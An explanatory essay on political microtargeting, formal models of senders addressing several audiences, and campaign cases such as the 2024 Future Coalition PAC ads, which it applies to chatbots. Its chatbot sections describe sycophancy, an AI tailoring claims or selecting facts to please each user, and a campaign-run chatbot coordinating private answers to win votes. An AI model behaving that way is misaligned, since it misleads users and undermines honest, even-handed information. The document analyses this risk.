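# What research on political microtargeting implies for AI that tailors its claims to each audience

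## Microtargeting, audience segments and tailored claims

Political microtargeting is the use of data about people to choose which political message each small group or individual receives. A campaign might show an ad about student grants to voters under 25, an ad about hospital waiting times to older voters, and nothing to people who always vote for the other side. The practice developed in the United States and has since spread. *Who Do Parties Target?*, a study of 2.5 million Facebook and Instagram ads from 113 national elections in 95 countries, describes digital targeting as a near-universal feature of campaigns.

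One worry about political microtargeting is that a candidate can tell different voters different things without anyone noticing. Chatbots such as ChatGPT raise a similar worry because they can adapt their answers to each user in private, usually without a campaign strategist involved. Researchers have had much longer to study campaigns than chatbots, and how far their findings on campaigns apply to chatbots depends largely on how similar the two cases are.

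Microtargeting has no widely accepted definition, according to Germany's development ministry (BMZ, 2024). *Are microtargeted campaign messages more negative and diverse?* (López Ortega, 2022) reviews several competing definitions and distinguishes microtargeting from the older practice of targeting by place or television programme. A party using the older method might advertise its pension policy in districts full of retired people, but its ads would also reach the young people who live there. A party that microtargets can reach everyone over 65 in any district. Those over-65s form a segment, which is a group of people whom a sender treats alike because they share recorded or inferred traits. Tailoring means changing any part of a message (topic, emphasis, wording or claim) to suit the person or segment receiving it.

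### How a campaign microtargets

Microtargeting in the United States starts with the voter file, the official register of voters that each state keeps. *Political Campaigns and Big Data* (Nickerson and Rogers, 2014) describes how campaigns use it; Nickerson had directed experiments for Barack Obama's 2012 campaign. The file gives a voter's date of birth, address and often a phone number, and it shows whether the person voted in past elections, but never for whom. Analysts add census figures for the neighbourhood and past results for the precinct. They can also buy records of magazine subscriptions and car purchases, but these are expensive, cover few people and add almost nothing once the analyst knows someone's past behaviour. Most of the useful information comes from the voters themselves. For example, if someone opens a campaign's emails about taxes twice as often as its other emails,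 the campaign can send that person more emails about taxes.

Analysts use these records to calculate three kinds of score for each voter. A behaviour score is the probability that the person will do something, such as vote or donate. A support score runs from 0 to 100, and a score of 70 means that about 70% of people with that score would prefer the candidate. Half the people who score 50 may be firm supporters and the other half firm opponents, so that score does not mark someone as undecided. A responsiveness score estimates how much a message would change the person's probability of backing the candidate. To calculate it, the campaign sends the message to a random sample of voters, leaves a comparable sample alone, polls both, and identifies the kinds of people whose support the message changed most. It then uses that pattern to score everyone else on the file.

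The campaign uses the scores to divide voters into segments and treats each one differently. It reminds likely supporters who often don't vote to do so. It sends voters identified as persuadable in the experiment an argument on whatever subject seems to concern them, and it avoids people who seem likely to react badly.

Campaigns now deliver ads largely through platforms, which have their own data. Sapiezynski, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) describe how this works on Facebook in *On the Use of Proxies in Political Ad Targeting*. An advertiser can pick an audience by location, age, education and more than 50,000 interests. It can upload a list of names, emails or phone numbers, which Facebook matches to accounts, and it can ask for a "lookalike" audience of users who resemble the people on the list. It can also use any of these criteria to exclude people. The budget rarely covers everyone in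 the chosen audience, so Facebook's software, which the campaign does not control, then selects who sees the ad, based on the advertiser's goal (clicks, for instance) and on keeping users on the platform.

Advertisers can use Facebook's guesses about people to target a group even when the guesses are wrong. Sapiezynski and colleagues found that most users with the interest "The Breakfast Club (movie)" were Black, probably because Facebook's software had mislabeled interest in a radio show of the same name as interest in the 1985 film. An advertiser who wanted to reach Black voters, or to avoid them, could still use that interest.

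Campaigns keep testing while their ads are running. *The role of digital marketing in political campaigns* (Chester and Montgomery, 2017) describes "dynamic creative", ads whose content a campaign can change over time to show very specific messages to particular individuals. Donald Trump's 2016 campaign ran up to 175,000 variants of the same ad in a day, according to Sapiezynski and colleagues. Most campaigns use simpler methods. Mads Hove and colleagues analysed millions of ads from close to 100 countries, and the usual targeting criteria were just age and location, according to the University of Amsterdam's account of Hove's 2025 thesis.

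Political microtargeting is older than the internet. Moriyama (2022), in *Empire of Direct Mail*, traces it to the American conservatives who took up computerised letters after the Second World War. By 1978 the fundraiser Richard Viguerie kept some fifteen million names on three thousand rolls of magnetic tape, and his company sent out appeals on single issues such as gun control, abortion and the Panama Canal treaties. Unlike a television broadcast, a letter could vary with its reader, and no editor or broadcasting regulator saw it first. George W. Bush's 2004 campaign combined voter records with customer data from shops and car dealers, and Obama's in 2008 added large surveys. Sapiezynski and colleagues note that online ads still took less than 1.7% of American political advertising budgets in 2012. In 2016 Facebook was at the centre of Trump's campaign, which also hired Cambridge Analytica,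 the firm that became notorious for building psychological profiles from Facebook data. Europe followed more slowly. López Ortega studied national elections in Germany, Austria, Italy and Sweden in 2017 and 2018, and found extensive microtargeting only in Sweden's, the last of these.

### Four things a sender can vary

Suppose a candidate for a regional parliament has to address a planned motorway that would cut the drive between two towns by twenty minutes but cross a marsh. She is interested in two audience segments, commuters who drive that route and members of conservation groups.

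She can vary whom she addresses. If she buys ads only for the commuters, the conservationists hear nothing from her, even though she has not changed a word of any message. The article *Online Political Microtargeting* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Möller and colleagues, 2025; first published in 2018) lists this among the dangers of microtargeting, since a campaign may ignore whole groups that it does not expect to vote or does not need.

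Or she can address both groups and vary the topic, sending the commuters an ad about the motorway and the conservationists one about her plan to clean up the river. Both plans are in her manifesto. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues make a good case for this kind of selection. A 20-year-old with no interest in politics may look up a party for the first time because an ad mentioned university funding. They also point out that a voter who hears about only one issue may take the party for a one-issue party, and will not learn how much that issue matters to the party compared with everything else. According to the University of Amsterdam, Hove sees a similar risk between age groups, because younger voters tend to get ads about education and older ones ads about healthcare or inflation. Each group may come to think that the parties care only about the subjects in its own ads.

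She can also vary the framing, meaning which side of a claim she emphasises and how she words it. Suppose she will vote for the motorway if it runs through a tunnel under the marsh. Her ad for commuters opens with the twenty minutes and mentions the tunnel further down, while her ad for conservationists opens with the tunnel. Anyone who reads either ad to the end learns the same position.

Last, she can vary her substantive claims, which are the statements of fact, promises and positions in a message, as distinct from its tone or wording. If she tells the commuters that she will vote for the road and the conservationists that she will vote against it, she has sent contradictory messages. Messages from one sender to different audiences are contradictory if they cannot all be true or if they make promises that the sender cannot all keep.

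Few politicians would be that crude. More likely, a copywriter trims the commuters' ad to make it punchier and cuts the condition about the tunnel, leaving a flat promise to vote for the motorway. The conservationists' ad still promises no motorway without a tunnel. She can keep both promises if the tunnel turns out to be affordable, but otherwise she will have to break her word to one group. The cut turned a difference in emphasis into a contradiction because it changed what she had committed herself to do, and a reader who saw only one of the ads could not have spotted this.

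A harder case involves no broken promise. Suppose the candidate is already in parliament, where she voted for the budget that pays for the motorway and, some months later, voted to send the route back for a new environmental review that could end the project. Her campaign shows commuters an ad about the first vote and conservationists an ad about the second. Both ads are accurate, but at least one group comes away with a false belief, because the commuters think she will get the road built and the conservationists think she will stop it.

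Both messages are true, so they are not contradictory under the definition above, but they produce conflicting beliefs. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues describe a similar case, in which an imaginary politician shows a plan to curb immigration to a voter who seems to dislike immigrants, and a plan to fight job discrimination against immigrants to a voter who seems progressive. The politician says something different to each "without technically lying".

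In the candidate's defense, every leaflet leaves things out, and a voter who follows the news could find out about both votes. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues expect general news coverage to blunt the effect of targeted ads. But the candidate could easily foresee what each group would conclude, and one more sentence in either ad would have corrected it. The problem is also hard to measure, because a researcher who compares the two texts will find nothing false in them. To find the conflict, the researcher has to ask both audiences what they now believe.

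### When the sender is a chatbot

In September 2026 Adam Johnson, a graphic designer in West Virginia, spent hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) reports that he told the chatbot he usually votes Republican, except when the candidate belongs to Trump's Make America Great Again movement, and that he leans left on immigration. He described ChatGPT as "just kind of a people pleaser."

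Johnson belongs to a minority, though not a tiny one. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a poll of 2,140 US adults by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research, published in October 2026. In the poll, 21% had used or planned to use AI to learn about a candidate or an issue on the ballot, and 10% had used or planned to use it to decide whom to vote for. Labow reads these figures as low, and they include people who only planned to use AI, but a fifth of American adults is more than 50 million people.

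A chatbot can learn about a user in several ways. The user can simply state the information, as Johnson did. Many chatbots also have a stored memory, which carries facts from earlier conversations into later ones, so a mention of church in March may still affect the answer when the same person asks about abortion law in October. Custom instructions are a note that the user writes once ("I run a dairy farm, keep answers short") and the software attaches to every new conversation. A user's wording also provides information. Someone who asks about the "death tax" probably learned the phrase in different places from someone who asks about the "estate tax", and a language model can detect the difference even if neither person mentions their politics. Campaigns also get much of their useful information from people themselves, but a chatbot can get it without a voter file.

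Much of this adjustment is harmless or helpful, such as a simpler explanation for a beginner. It becomes a problem with sycophancy, a language model's tendency to fit its answers to what the user seems to believe or want to hear. Suppose two people ask a chatbot whether the motorway would be good for the region, and one mentions a long commute and the other a love of wading birds. If both answers cover journey times and the marsh but in a different order, only the framing has changed. If the first person reads that the road will reduce traffic and the second that it will increase it, the claim has changed. A selective answer falls between these two cases, because what it says is true but it leaves out relevant facts. Rafael Batista, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told NPR that a chatbot may pick out material that supports the way a voter already leans, which leaves the voter more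 certain but no better informed. ChatGPT did better than this on at least one point in the exchange NPR printed. Because the Democratic candidate for the Senate had published little on immigration, it did not attribute standard Democratic positions on the subject to her.

Unlike an ad's audience, a chatbot's user starts the exchange and largely sets the subject, which affects how much of the campaign research applies. A chatbot has little control over whom it addresses and less control over the topic than the motorway candidate had, but it can still vary framing, selection and claims.

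A chatbot also composes each reply only when someone asks for it, whereas a campaign finishes its ad before the first voter sees it, and a platform can keep a copy for others to inspect. The same person may get different wording by asking a chatbot the same question twice. Different answers to two people are therefore weak evidence of tailoring unless someone has repeated the question many times.

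Even a narrowly targeted ad goes to a whole segment, and anyone in it can send a screenshot to a journalist or to the other side. But only one person sees a chatbot's reply, and that person has no particular reason to suspect that a neighbour would have got a different one.

Finally, a chatbot's makers may not intend to persuade anyone. López Ortega's definition of online microtargeting includes the pursuit of a political outcome, so a chatbot that tells a commuter what they hope to hear about the motorway would not qualify if its makers have no stake in the election. OpenAI told NPR that it monitors its models for bias to keep ChatGPT politically neutral. Even without an intent to persuade, the commuter may end up just as misinformed. A campaign could also set up its own chatbot with instructions to win votes, and its answers would still be private.

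## Formal models of a speaker with several audiences

Since the 1980s economists have built small mathematical models of speakers who face more than one audience, mostly assuming that everyone involved is rational. These models show what speakers would gain by contradicting themselves and what the audiences would have to be like for it to work, so readers can check one at a time whether the assumptions hold for a chatbot. The models cannot show how often politicians contradict themselves.

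### Cheap talk in public and in private

*Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) presents the simplest model of this kind. A sender knows which of two states of the world is true, and two receivers do not. Each receiver must choose between two actions, and which one is better for her depends on the state. Both receivers' choices affect the sender's payoff. Before they act, he can make claims about the state, but these are "cheap talk": making a claim does not itself change his payoff, nobody can check it, and it does not bind him. A receiver will therefore believe him only if he has no reason to lie.

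In this example, the sender is the motorway candidate from the previous section, and the state of the world is whether she really intends to vote for the road or against it. Commuters will back her if they think she is for it, and conservationists will back her if they think she is against it. Suppose each group's backing is worth 3 to her if she really intends to vote the way that group wants, but only 1 if she doesn't, because the group will turn on her after the vote.

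If the speaker addresses only the commuters, she gains by saying she is for the road whether or not she is, so a sensible commuter learns nothing from it. Conservationists likewise learn nothing when she tells them alone that she is against it. At a public meeting, she has to give both groups the same answer. If she is for the road, saying so wins her 3 from the commuters, while lying would win her only 1 from the conservationists. If she is against it, the truth wins her 3 from the conservationists and the lie only 1 from the commuters. Both groups can therefore believe what she says in public, although neither could believe her in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline, and one of their possible examples is a politician with liberal and conservative constituents.

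Let v be what the sender gains when the commuters believe the truth instead of the lie, and w the same for the conservationists. Both can vary by state, and a negative value means that the sender prefers to deceive that group. Private talk with the commuters is credible only if v is at least zero in both states, and private talk with the conservationists only if w is. In public the sender must deceive both groups or neither, so public talk is credible only if v + w is at least zero in both states. For the candidate, v is 3 if she is for the road and −1 if she is against it, while w is −1 and 3. The sum is 2 in both states, so she meets the condition for public talk but not for private talk with either group.

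This works only because she values support more when she deserves it. A candidate who cared only about votes on election day would tell the whole meeting whatever pleased the larger group, even if it were false, because speaking in public only prevents her from telling each group something different.

Publicity can also make a speaker less honest, which Farrell and Gibbons call subversion. The writer of a reference may be franker if the person it describes will never read it, and heads of state who had to negotiate in public might only posture. In their model, a public forum never destroys honesty that exists with each audience separately, because the speaker's gain from honesty in public is the sum of its gains with each audience, and neither is negative. This result depends on the model having only two states. *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences* (McLean, 2008) extended the model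 to three types of sender and found cases where private talk is credible but no public talk is. *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences* (Battaglini and Makarov) tested a version of the game in the laboratory and found clear evidence that adding another audience changed communication between the sender and the original receiver.

The candidate could also keep quiet. If both groups give her the benefit of the doubt, she gets 3 + 1 = 4 from silence, compared with 3 from honesty in public. Farrell and Gibbons mention a government that is known to be planning a highway through one of two neighbourhoods and wants the residents of both to keep investing there. The government may do best by not revealing which neighbourhood it is. Farrell and Gibbons expect a speaker in this position to avoid public statements, though he might still make "(necessarily meaningless!) statements in private".

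### Three voters and a biased study

Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow's 2011 model of Bayesian persuasion gives the sender the extra power to commit, before learning the truth, to a rule that fixes which message he sends in each state. The receivers know the rule. A government that commissions a study is in roughly this position if it picks the researcher and the method and then has to release the results, whatever they are. The receivers update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, so the sender can't fool them on average, but he can choose how much they find out.

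*Persuading Strategic Voters* (Kerman, Herings and Karos, 2020) gives an example in which a committee of three decides by majority vote whether to ban cars on certain days. Everyone starts out believing there is a 30% chance that the ban would do good. Each member votes for it if she thinks that chance is at least 50%. The government wants the ban to pass whether or not it would do good. If the government provides no evidence, the ban fails, and if it commissions a completely honest study, the ban passes 30% of the time.

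A slanted public study does better. Suppose it always reports "yes" when the ban is good, and when the ban is bad it reports "yes" with probability x. After a "yes", the chance that the ban is good is

0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7x).

The members will follow a "yes" only if at least half of all "yes" reports are true, so the government can add at most one false "yes" for each true one. True "yes" reports have probability 0.3 and false ones have probability 0.7x, where x is the chance that the government reports "yes" when the truth is "no". The government therefore sets x at 3/7, the largest value that keeps 0.7x from exceeding 0.3. The ban then passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 0.6.

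It could instead write to each member privately, hiring three researchers who err independently, each biased in the same way as before. A bad ban then passes if at least two of the three report "yes", which has probability 3 × (3/7)² × (4/7) + (3/7)³, or about 0.39. Overall, the ban passes about 58% of the time, slightly less often than with the public study.

The government gains only when it coordinates the private messages. If the ban is good, all three members get "yes". If it is bad, then with probability 9/14 the government picks two members at random and sends them "yes" while the other gets "no", and otherwise all three get "no". Each member's chance of a "yes" on a bad ban is 2/3 × 9/14 = 3/7, the same as before, so she still votes for the ban when she gets one. Two votes are enough to pass the ban, so it passes with probability 0.3 + 0.7 × 9/14 = 0.75.

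| What the government does | Chance that a bad ban passes | Chance that the ban passes overall |
|---|---|---|
| Honest study | 0% | 30% |
| Slanted public study | 43% | 60% |
| Private messages, independent | 39% | 58% |
| Private messages, coordinated | 64% | 75% |

Under all three slanted schemes, each member hears "yes" 60% of the time, and half of those messages are true. When the public study wins approval for a bad ban, it convinces all three members, though two would be enough. The coordinated scheme sends a false "yes" to only two members at a time, so it passes more bad bans with the same number of false messages. Each member is right to think that a "yes" has an even chance of being true, yet only 40% of the bans that pass under the coordinated scheme are good (0.3 out of 0.75).

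*Persuading Communicating Voters* (Kerman and Tenev, 2022) restates the general formula. With n voters, of whom k must agree, the best coordinated scheme succeeds with probability (n + k)/k times the prior, up to a maximum of 1. For three voters, a quota of two and a prior of 0.3, this gives 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75. If the vote must be unanimous, k equals n and the probability is 0.6, the same as for the public study, because the scheme needs every vote. With 101 voters and a simple majority, it is 0.89.

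So how much a sender gains from private messages depends on what the sender wants from the group. *Private Bayesian persuasion* (Arieli and Babichenko, 2019) studies a sender who wants people to adopt a product, where each person decides individually and is unaffected by what the others do. The paper derives the best private messages for a sender who values adopters more together than separately, and for one who values each extra adopter less than the last. A sender for whom every yes was worth the same amount would gain nothing by messaging the three committee members separately, since each of them says yes 60% of the time either way.

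### Voters who compare notes

The coordinated scheme depends on the members keeping their messages private. When the ban is bad and two members get "yes", the third gets "no", and under the government's rule that mixture never occurs with a good ban. If two members show each other their messages, both vote against the ban whenever the messages differ. The ban then passes only if it is good or if those two are the pair who got "yes", so its probability of passing is 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/14 = 0.45. If all three share, only good bans pass, and the probability drops to 0.3. A government that expected members to share their messages would go back to the public study, which gives the ban a 60% chance of passing.

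Kerman and Tenev describe a similar case in which a chief executive wants a board of three to approve a new hire and the prior is one third. The executive succeeds five times in six if the board members don't talk to each other. If two of them share the messages they receive, the executive can do no better than address everyone publicly, which succeeds two times in three. In a group of any size, private messages are no more effective than public ones if everyone sees everyone else's messages.

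Partial sharing in larger groups hinders the sender much less. Kerman and Tenev find that the sender can often still reach the maximum when voters talk only to their direct neighbours in a network, and that an additional link between voters sometimes helps the sender. If voters talk only within closed circles of friends, for example, the sender can give everyone in a circle the same message and vary the message between circles. A campaign's segments may well work like this, because people with similar traits often know one another, and two commuters who compare ads will find that the ads match.

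Anyone who can compare what a sender told different audiences could expose the sender. Voters needn't make the comparison themselves. A journalist who has both the commuters' ad and the conservationists' ad can do it for them, which is one argument for public ad archives. A sender who expects such a comparison also has less reason to send conflicting messages. *Leakage-Robust Bayesian Persuasion* (Haghtalab, Qiao and Yang, 2024) studies the case between complete secrecy and complete publicity, where one or more private messages may leak. It examines how a sender should design those messages and how much the sender loses by guarding against leaks.

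### Voters who ask when their vote matters

The 75% also depends on members voting for whatever looks best to them without considering what the others will do. Suppose a member who has received a "yes" asks when her vote would decide the outcome. If the ban is good, all three have a "yes" and it passes without her. If it is bad, only one other member has a "yes", and it passes only with her vote. Her vote therefore matters only when the ban is bad, so she should vote against it even though it is as likely to be good as bad. The scheme collapses once members reason this way, which is an example of what political scientists call the swing voter's curse.

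Kerman and colleagues then look for the best scheme under which honest voting is still in each member's interest. Unless the vote must be unanimous, that scheme never leaves anyone with the deciding vote. With three voters, this means sending all of them the same message, which puts the government back at 60%.

This protection may hold only in very small groups. In an electorate of 101, the sender can persuade 52 people instead of 51 when the proposal is bad, so that no single vote is decisive. By the same arithmetic as before, this lowers the sender's chance of success only from 89% to 88%. *Persuasion and Information Aggregation in Elections* (Heese and Lauermann, 2019) studies voters who have different preferences and some information of their own. Without interference, a large election would produce the result that fully informed voters would choose. But a persuader who supplies extra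 information can get any outcome it likes in at least one equilibrium, even with almost no power to commit itself. It does so by exploiting voters' reasoning about when their votes are decisive, the same reasoning that protected the committee.

Results from other models vary. Wang (2015), in *Bayesian Persuasion with Multiple Receivers*, compared public and private persuasion of a committee and found that the sender never does better in private. Kerman and Tenev (2024) gave voters unequal weights and found that private messages often beat public ones even when the voters are sophisticated. The 75% therefore can't be assumed to be typical, but the example shows that private messages can help a sender even when every listener updates her beliefs correctly.

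### Models of targeted campaigns

Unlike the committee members, voters in an election want different things, and a campaign can choose which of them hears what. In *Strategic Extremism* (2005), Glaeser, Ponzetto and Shapiro asked why American parties take positions on abortion far from the typical voter's. In their model each party has a single platform, but its own supporters are more likely than other people to hear about it. Suppose a right-wing party moves a little further right. Its supporters notice and turn out in greater numbers, while many left-wing voters don't notice and so have no new reason to vote against it. The party therefore drifts away from the centre without contradicting itself.

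The party's drift from the centre grows with its ability to reach its supporters selectively, and shrinks if the news media quickly report what it tells them. The party would be better off without its private channel, because opposing voters, who can't see its platform, guess that a party with such a channel has moved and vote accordingly. If the party moved back to the centre, it would disappoint its supporters, and hardly anyone else would hear of it.

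Schipper and Woo (2019), in *Political Awareness, Microtargeting of Voters, and Negative Electoral Campaigning*, reach a much more optimistic conclusion. Voters in their model are unsure where the candidates stand and unaware of some issues. Candidates may be vague but can't lie. If candidates can microtarget, the election turns out as if every voter knew all the issues and all the candidates' positions.

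A conservationist gets a targeted ad from the candidate who supports the motorway, and it covers the river but not the motorway. She realises that the campaign knew what she cares about and would have mentioned the candidate's position on the motorway if she was going to like it, so she concludes that she wouldn't. She could not conclude this if everyone had received the same ad, because the candidate might have left out the motorway to avoid annoying commuters. If she has never heard of the motorway, she cannot notice that the ad leaves it out, but a rival who opposes it has every reason to tell her. In Schipper and Woo's model, competition between candidates is therefore necessary to make voters aware of issues, but not to resolve their doubts about where a candidate stands.

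The result requires a lot of a voter scrolling past an ad. She has to know that the ad was chosen for her and infer that whatever it omits is unfavorable to the sender. Schipper and Woo acknowledge that the result fails if voters lack these reasoning abilities. Negative campaigning can then compensate, at least in majoritarian elections.

But targeting can also lead voters to the wrong collective choice when candidates reveal only verifiable facts. In *Targeted Advertising in Elections* (Titova 2025), a challenger whose position is unknown runs against a status quo that everyone knows. He can win by revealing different true facts to voters with opposite preferences, even when the status quo is exactly what the median voter wants. This resembles the candidate who showed commuters her vote for the road budget and conservationists her vote for a new review. In an earlier version of the paper,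 Titova describes each message as just informative enough to persuade, and the challenger as lying by omission. Unlike Schipper and Woo's conservationist, a voter who sees such a message doesn't assume the worst, because on balance the challenger still looks better to her than the status quo. Titova proposes making all political ads public so that they can be compared, which would help voters choose correctly as a group.

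If senders can lie, targeting loses the advantage that Schipper and Woo found in it. *Microtargeting, voters' unawareness, and democracy* (van Gils, Müller and Prüfer, 2024) models an interest group that knows whether circumstances favour a left-wing or a right-wing policy and sends voters cheap talk about it. Moderate groups and voters change their preferred party with the circumstances, while radical groups and voters always prefer the same party. When messages are public, a moderate group tells the truth to inform moderate voters, and radical voters receive the same message. They won't switch parties, but the truth helps them decide whether voting is worth the trouble. With microtargeting, the group can still be honest with moderate voters while telling each radical voter whatever suits its own purposes. Radical voters know this, so they ignore its messages.

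Voters in this model may not know the political position of whoever is addressing them, whereas Schipper and Woo's voters can be unaware of a missing part of a platform. Moderate voters who don't know the sender's position sometimes believe a radical group and sometimes dismiss an honest moderate one. Van Gils and colleagues find that only this kind of unawareness can change who wins, though microtargeting alone still makes voters worse off. Voters do best when messages are public and they know who sent them, and worst when neither is true.

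Targeting can also inform voters and still serve the sender. In *Political Influence Through Microtargeting* (Eldar and Hidir, 2025), political content misleads nobody and helps people find out what they want. The paper's example has two voters, Lucy, who leans towards candidate A, and Ryan, who leans equally far towards B. Each has a 73% chance of voting. Seeing the content would usually make Lucy a little surer of her view and occasionally much less sure, and on average it would lower her chance of voting for A by about one percentage point. It would lower Ryan's chance of voting for B by the same amount. Candidate A should therefore send it only to Ryan, which would leave him better informed about his own preferences and slightly reduce B's expected votes.

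Van Gils and colleagues cite a more favorable result from a 2020 model by Hoffmann and coauthors. In this model, the sender has to be truthful, and both campaigners and voters can gain when campaigners use voter data to decide what to disclose to whom.

### Which assumptions fit a chatbot

The senders in these models have an aim that covers all their audiences, such as winning a majority. A general-purpose chatbot may have no such aim and just tend to agree with whoever is asking. It would then have no reason to ration false messages so that none were wasted, which is what raised the government's chances from 60% to 75%. A chatbot that answers each person separately is closer to the three independent researchers, who did slightly worse for the government than one public study. These models therefore give little reason to think that uncoordinated tailoring would swing a vote more effectively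 than a public statement.

That does not protect the individual user, because in all three slanted schemes a committee member facing a bad ban received a false "yes" three times in seven, whether or not anyone had coordinated the messages. Treating a chatbot's messages as independent is also only an approximation, because a single model may answer millions of people. If its answers are slanted the same way for all of them, the effect is more like that of a biased public study.

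The assumption that the speaker addresses each audience privately fits chatbots well. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users is like the candidate alone with the commuters, with no second audience to keep it honest. Farrell and Gibbons' listeners know what such a speaker wants, so they can protect themselves by ignoring him. A chatbot's users usually don't know which way it leans or whether it is adapting to them, so they are closer to the voters in van Gils and colleagues' model who can't tell who is addressing them. They also can't draw Schipper and Woo's conclusion from silence if they don't know that the answer was tailored to them. Unlike the candidates in Schipper and Woo's model, a chatbot can also say things that are false.

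Chatbots fit the commitment assumption of Bayesian persuasion better than most politicians do. Between updates, a chatbot with the same instructions follows a fixed rule, so the same input produces the same range of answers with the same probabilities. But Bayesian persuasion also assumes that the audience knows the rule. A chatbot's users don't, so they may not discount its answers correctly.

Researchers can estimate how a chatbot tailors its answers to different audiences by asking it the same question many times while posing as different people. They could hardly do this with a candidate at a private dinner. Because a chatbot's answers also vary by chance, people can learn less about tailoring from a few shared screenshots than they can from screenshots of a campaign's ads, but researchers can learn much more through systematic questioning.

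If a campaign runs the chatbot, the missing aim is back, and the campaign can coordinate the answers across everyone who asks.

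## Campaign ads on record: contradictory messages and how common they are

Journalists and researchers have caught only a handful of advertisers giving different groups conflicting messages, and most of those advertisers did not contradict themselves outright. The clearest contradiction on record came from an outside group, not a candidate, during the 2024 American presidential election.

### Opposite claims about Kamala Harris

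Future Coalition PAC was a super PAC, a group that can spend unlimited money on American elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with a candidate. Its treasurer was a Republican strategist, and all its money came from a single $3 million donation by Building America's Future, which does not have to name its donors, according to The Hill's *Super PAC hits Harris with contradictory ads on Israel* (2024). The Wall Street Journal reported that Elon Musk had given money to Building America's Future.

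The PAC's first ads praised Kamala Harris, the Democratic candidate. CNN (2024) reported on 13 September that the PAC had spent nearly $60,000 on YouTube ads in Michigan, which has a large Arab American population. Every ad stressed her support for Israel, and many drew attention to her husband, Doug Emhoff, who is Jewish. In one ad, quoted by The Hill, the narrator said, "We can trust she will always support Israel." The PAC apparently hoped the praise would put off voters angry about the war in Gaza.

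In the same month, the PAC began advertising in parts of Pennsylvania with many Jewish voters, where it accused Harris of the opposite. In one ad, it asked why she had supported "denying Israel the weapons needed to defeat the Hamas terrorists" and why she was "pandering to Palestine".

Journalists found the contradictory ads in ad archives, public databases of political ads that the platforms keep, usually with spending and audience figures. CNN found the Michigan ads in Google's Ads Transparency Center, and Jewish Insider's *New Republican super PAC airing contradictory ads about Harris’ Israel record* (2024) traced the Pennsylvania ones through Facebook's ad library. 404 Media's *This Is Exactly How an Elon Musk-Funded PAC Is Microtargeting* then used targeting data that Snapchat publishes to show that the PAC picked its audiences there by choosing ZIP codes where many Muslims or many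 Jews live. This is closer to the older practice of targeting by place than to microtargeting, and the PAC could have done much the same with leaflets.

The PAC ran 44 ads about presidential candidates on Facebook and Instagram, which were shown about 20.8 million times and cost an estimated $338,578, according to the *Final 2024 Report* (2024) from Syracuse University's Institute for Democracy, Journalism & Citizenship. The report describes the two sets of ads as almost the same argument with the sides switched. The PAC's original Facebook page had disappeared by then, and some of the ads came from a newer page called FC PAC. The Syracuse researchers linked the two pages through a shared email address, website and phone number. Each page had run both kinds of ad.

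These ads strictly contradicted each other. If Harris had stood with Israel "again and again", as the PAC told Michigan, she could not also have tried to deny it the weapons to fight Hamas. Other pairs are less clearly contradictory. The PAC told one state that Harris had put protesters in their place and the other that she had shown sympathy for protesters, but she could have done both on different occasions.

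This PAC made incompatible claims about somebody else, whereas the usual worry about microtargeting is that candidates will make incompatible promises. The contradiction was probably less risky for the PAC, because a candidate who wins has to disappoint one of the two groups, while the PAC was never going to hold office or ask anyone for a vote. After both parties criticised the ads, the PAC responded with another round, according to Jewish Insider's *Future Coalition PAC continues to air inflammatory ads targeting Harris’ Israel record*. The new Michigan ads called Harris and Emhoff "America's pro-Israel power couple". By then the group had spent nearly $1.6 million. Publishing ads so that people can compare them may therefore do little to restrain a sender with no reputation to protect, although it can still help voters who hear about the comparison.

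Harris's own campaign also showed different ads in the two states. *Harris Running Two Ads on Israel and Gaza* (Goddard, 2024) quotes a CNN report that the campaign was "amplifying different parts of her message". Fox News' *Harris campaign targets different messages about Israel-Hamas war to Jewish, Arab-American voters* reports that the Pennsylvania ad used a passage from her convention speech in which she promised to "always stand up for Israel’s right to defend itself". Mediaite's *CNN Calls Out Harris Airing Two Entirely Different Messages* quotes the Michigan ad, in which she said that what had happened in Gaza was "devastating" and that she would not be silent.

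This was selective emphasis. Harris openly supported Israel's right to defend itself and deplored the suffering in Gaza, and those positions are compatible. But the campaign cut from the Pennsylvania ad a message it was advertising to the other audience. CNN noticed that the ad skipped two paragraphs of the speech between the lines it used, and in those paragraphs Harris had called the suffering "heartbreaking", according to The Daily Wire, a conservative outlet. A voter who saw only one of the ads could easily have misjudged her priorities, though none of these reports covers what voters believed.

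CNN said in an on-air caption that Harris's message depended on where viewers lived. The caption was accurate, but it would fit the PAC's ads just as well, even though the PAC's claims, unlike Harris's, could not all be true.

In the last days before the election, some Pennsylvania voters received anonymous texts that appeared to come from Harris supporters. One included a screenshot of the CNN story and said of her conflicting ads, "It is just what she has to do to be able to win." The Forward's *Anonymous texts to Pennsylvania voters suggest Harris is duplicitous on Israel* reports that at least four people received such texts and that a professor at the University of Pittsburgh at first thought they were real. Reporters at The Verge traced the texts to a company that works with a Republican consultant. No ad archive covers text messages, and these became public because recipients posted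 screenshots.

### The FDP's two climate ads

The best-known European case comes from Germany's federal election of September 2021. In April that year, the late-night television programme ZDF Magazin Royale and the privacy campaigner Max Schrems asked viewers to install Who Targets Me, a browser extension that records the political ads its users see on Facebook and how the advertisers targeted them. According to Dark Reading's *Bundestag Bungle*, 17,451 people installed it, and it recorded 2 million targeted ads. The programme presented its findings on 24 September, two days before the vote.

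One finding was that the Free Democratic Party (FDP), a pro-business liberal party, had shown people with "green" interests an ad promising more climate protection through a state limit on carbon dioxide. Its ad for frequent travellers rejected "state measures, restrictions on freedom or bans" as a response to challenges such as climate change.

ZDF called the two ads contradictory, and at face value they are, because a state limit is a state measure. The party's published policy makes them look less damning, since a party can consistently support a hard cap on emissions and oppose bans. In May 2021 the FDP (2021) had proposed a national emissions cap determined by the Paris climate targets. Companies would trade permits under the cap, so the market would determine where emissions were cut and the government would not prescribe methods. In the same month the FDP opposed a Green proposal to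 ban short-haul flights, and its general secretary argued that competition, not the state, should determine what does most for the climate.

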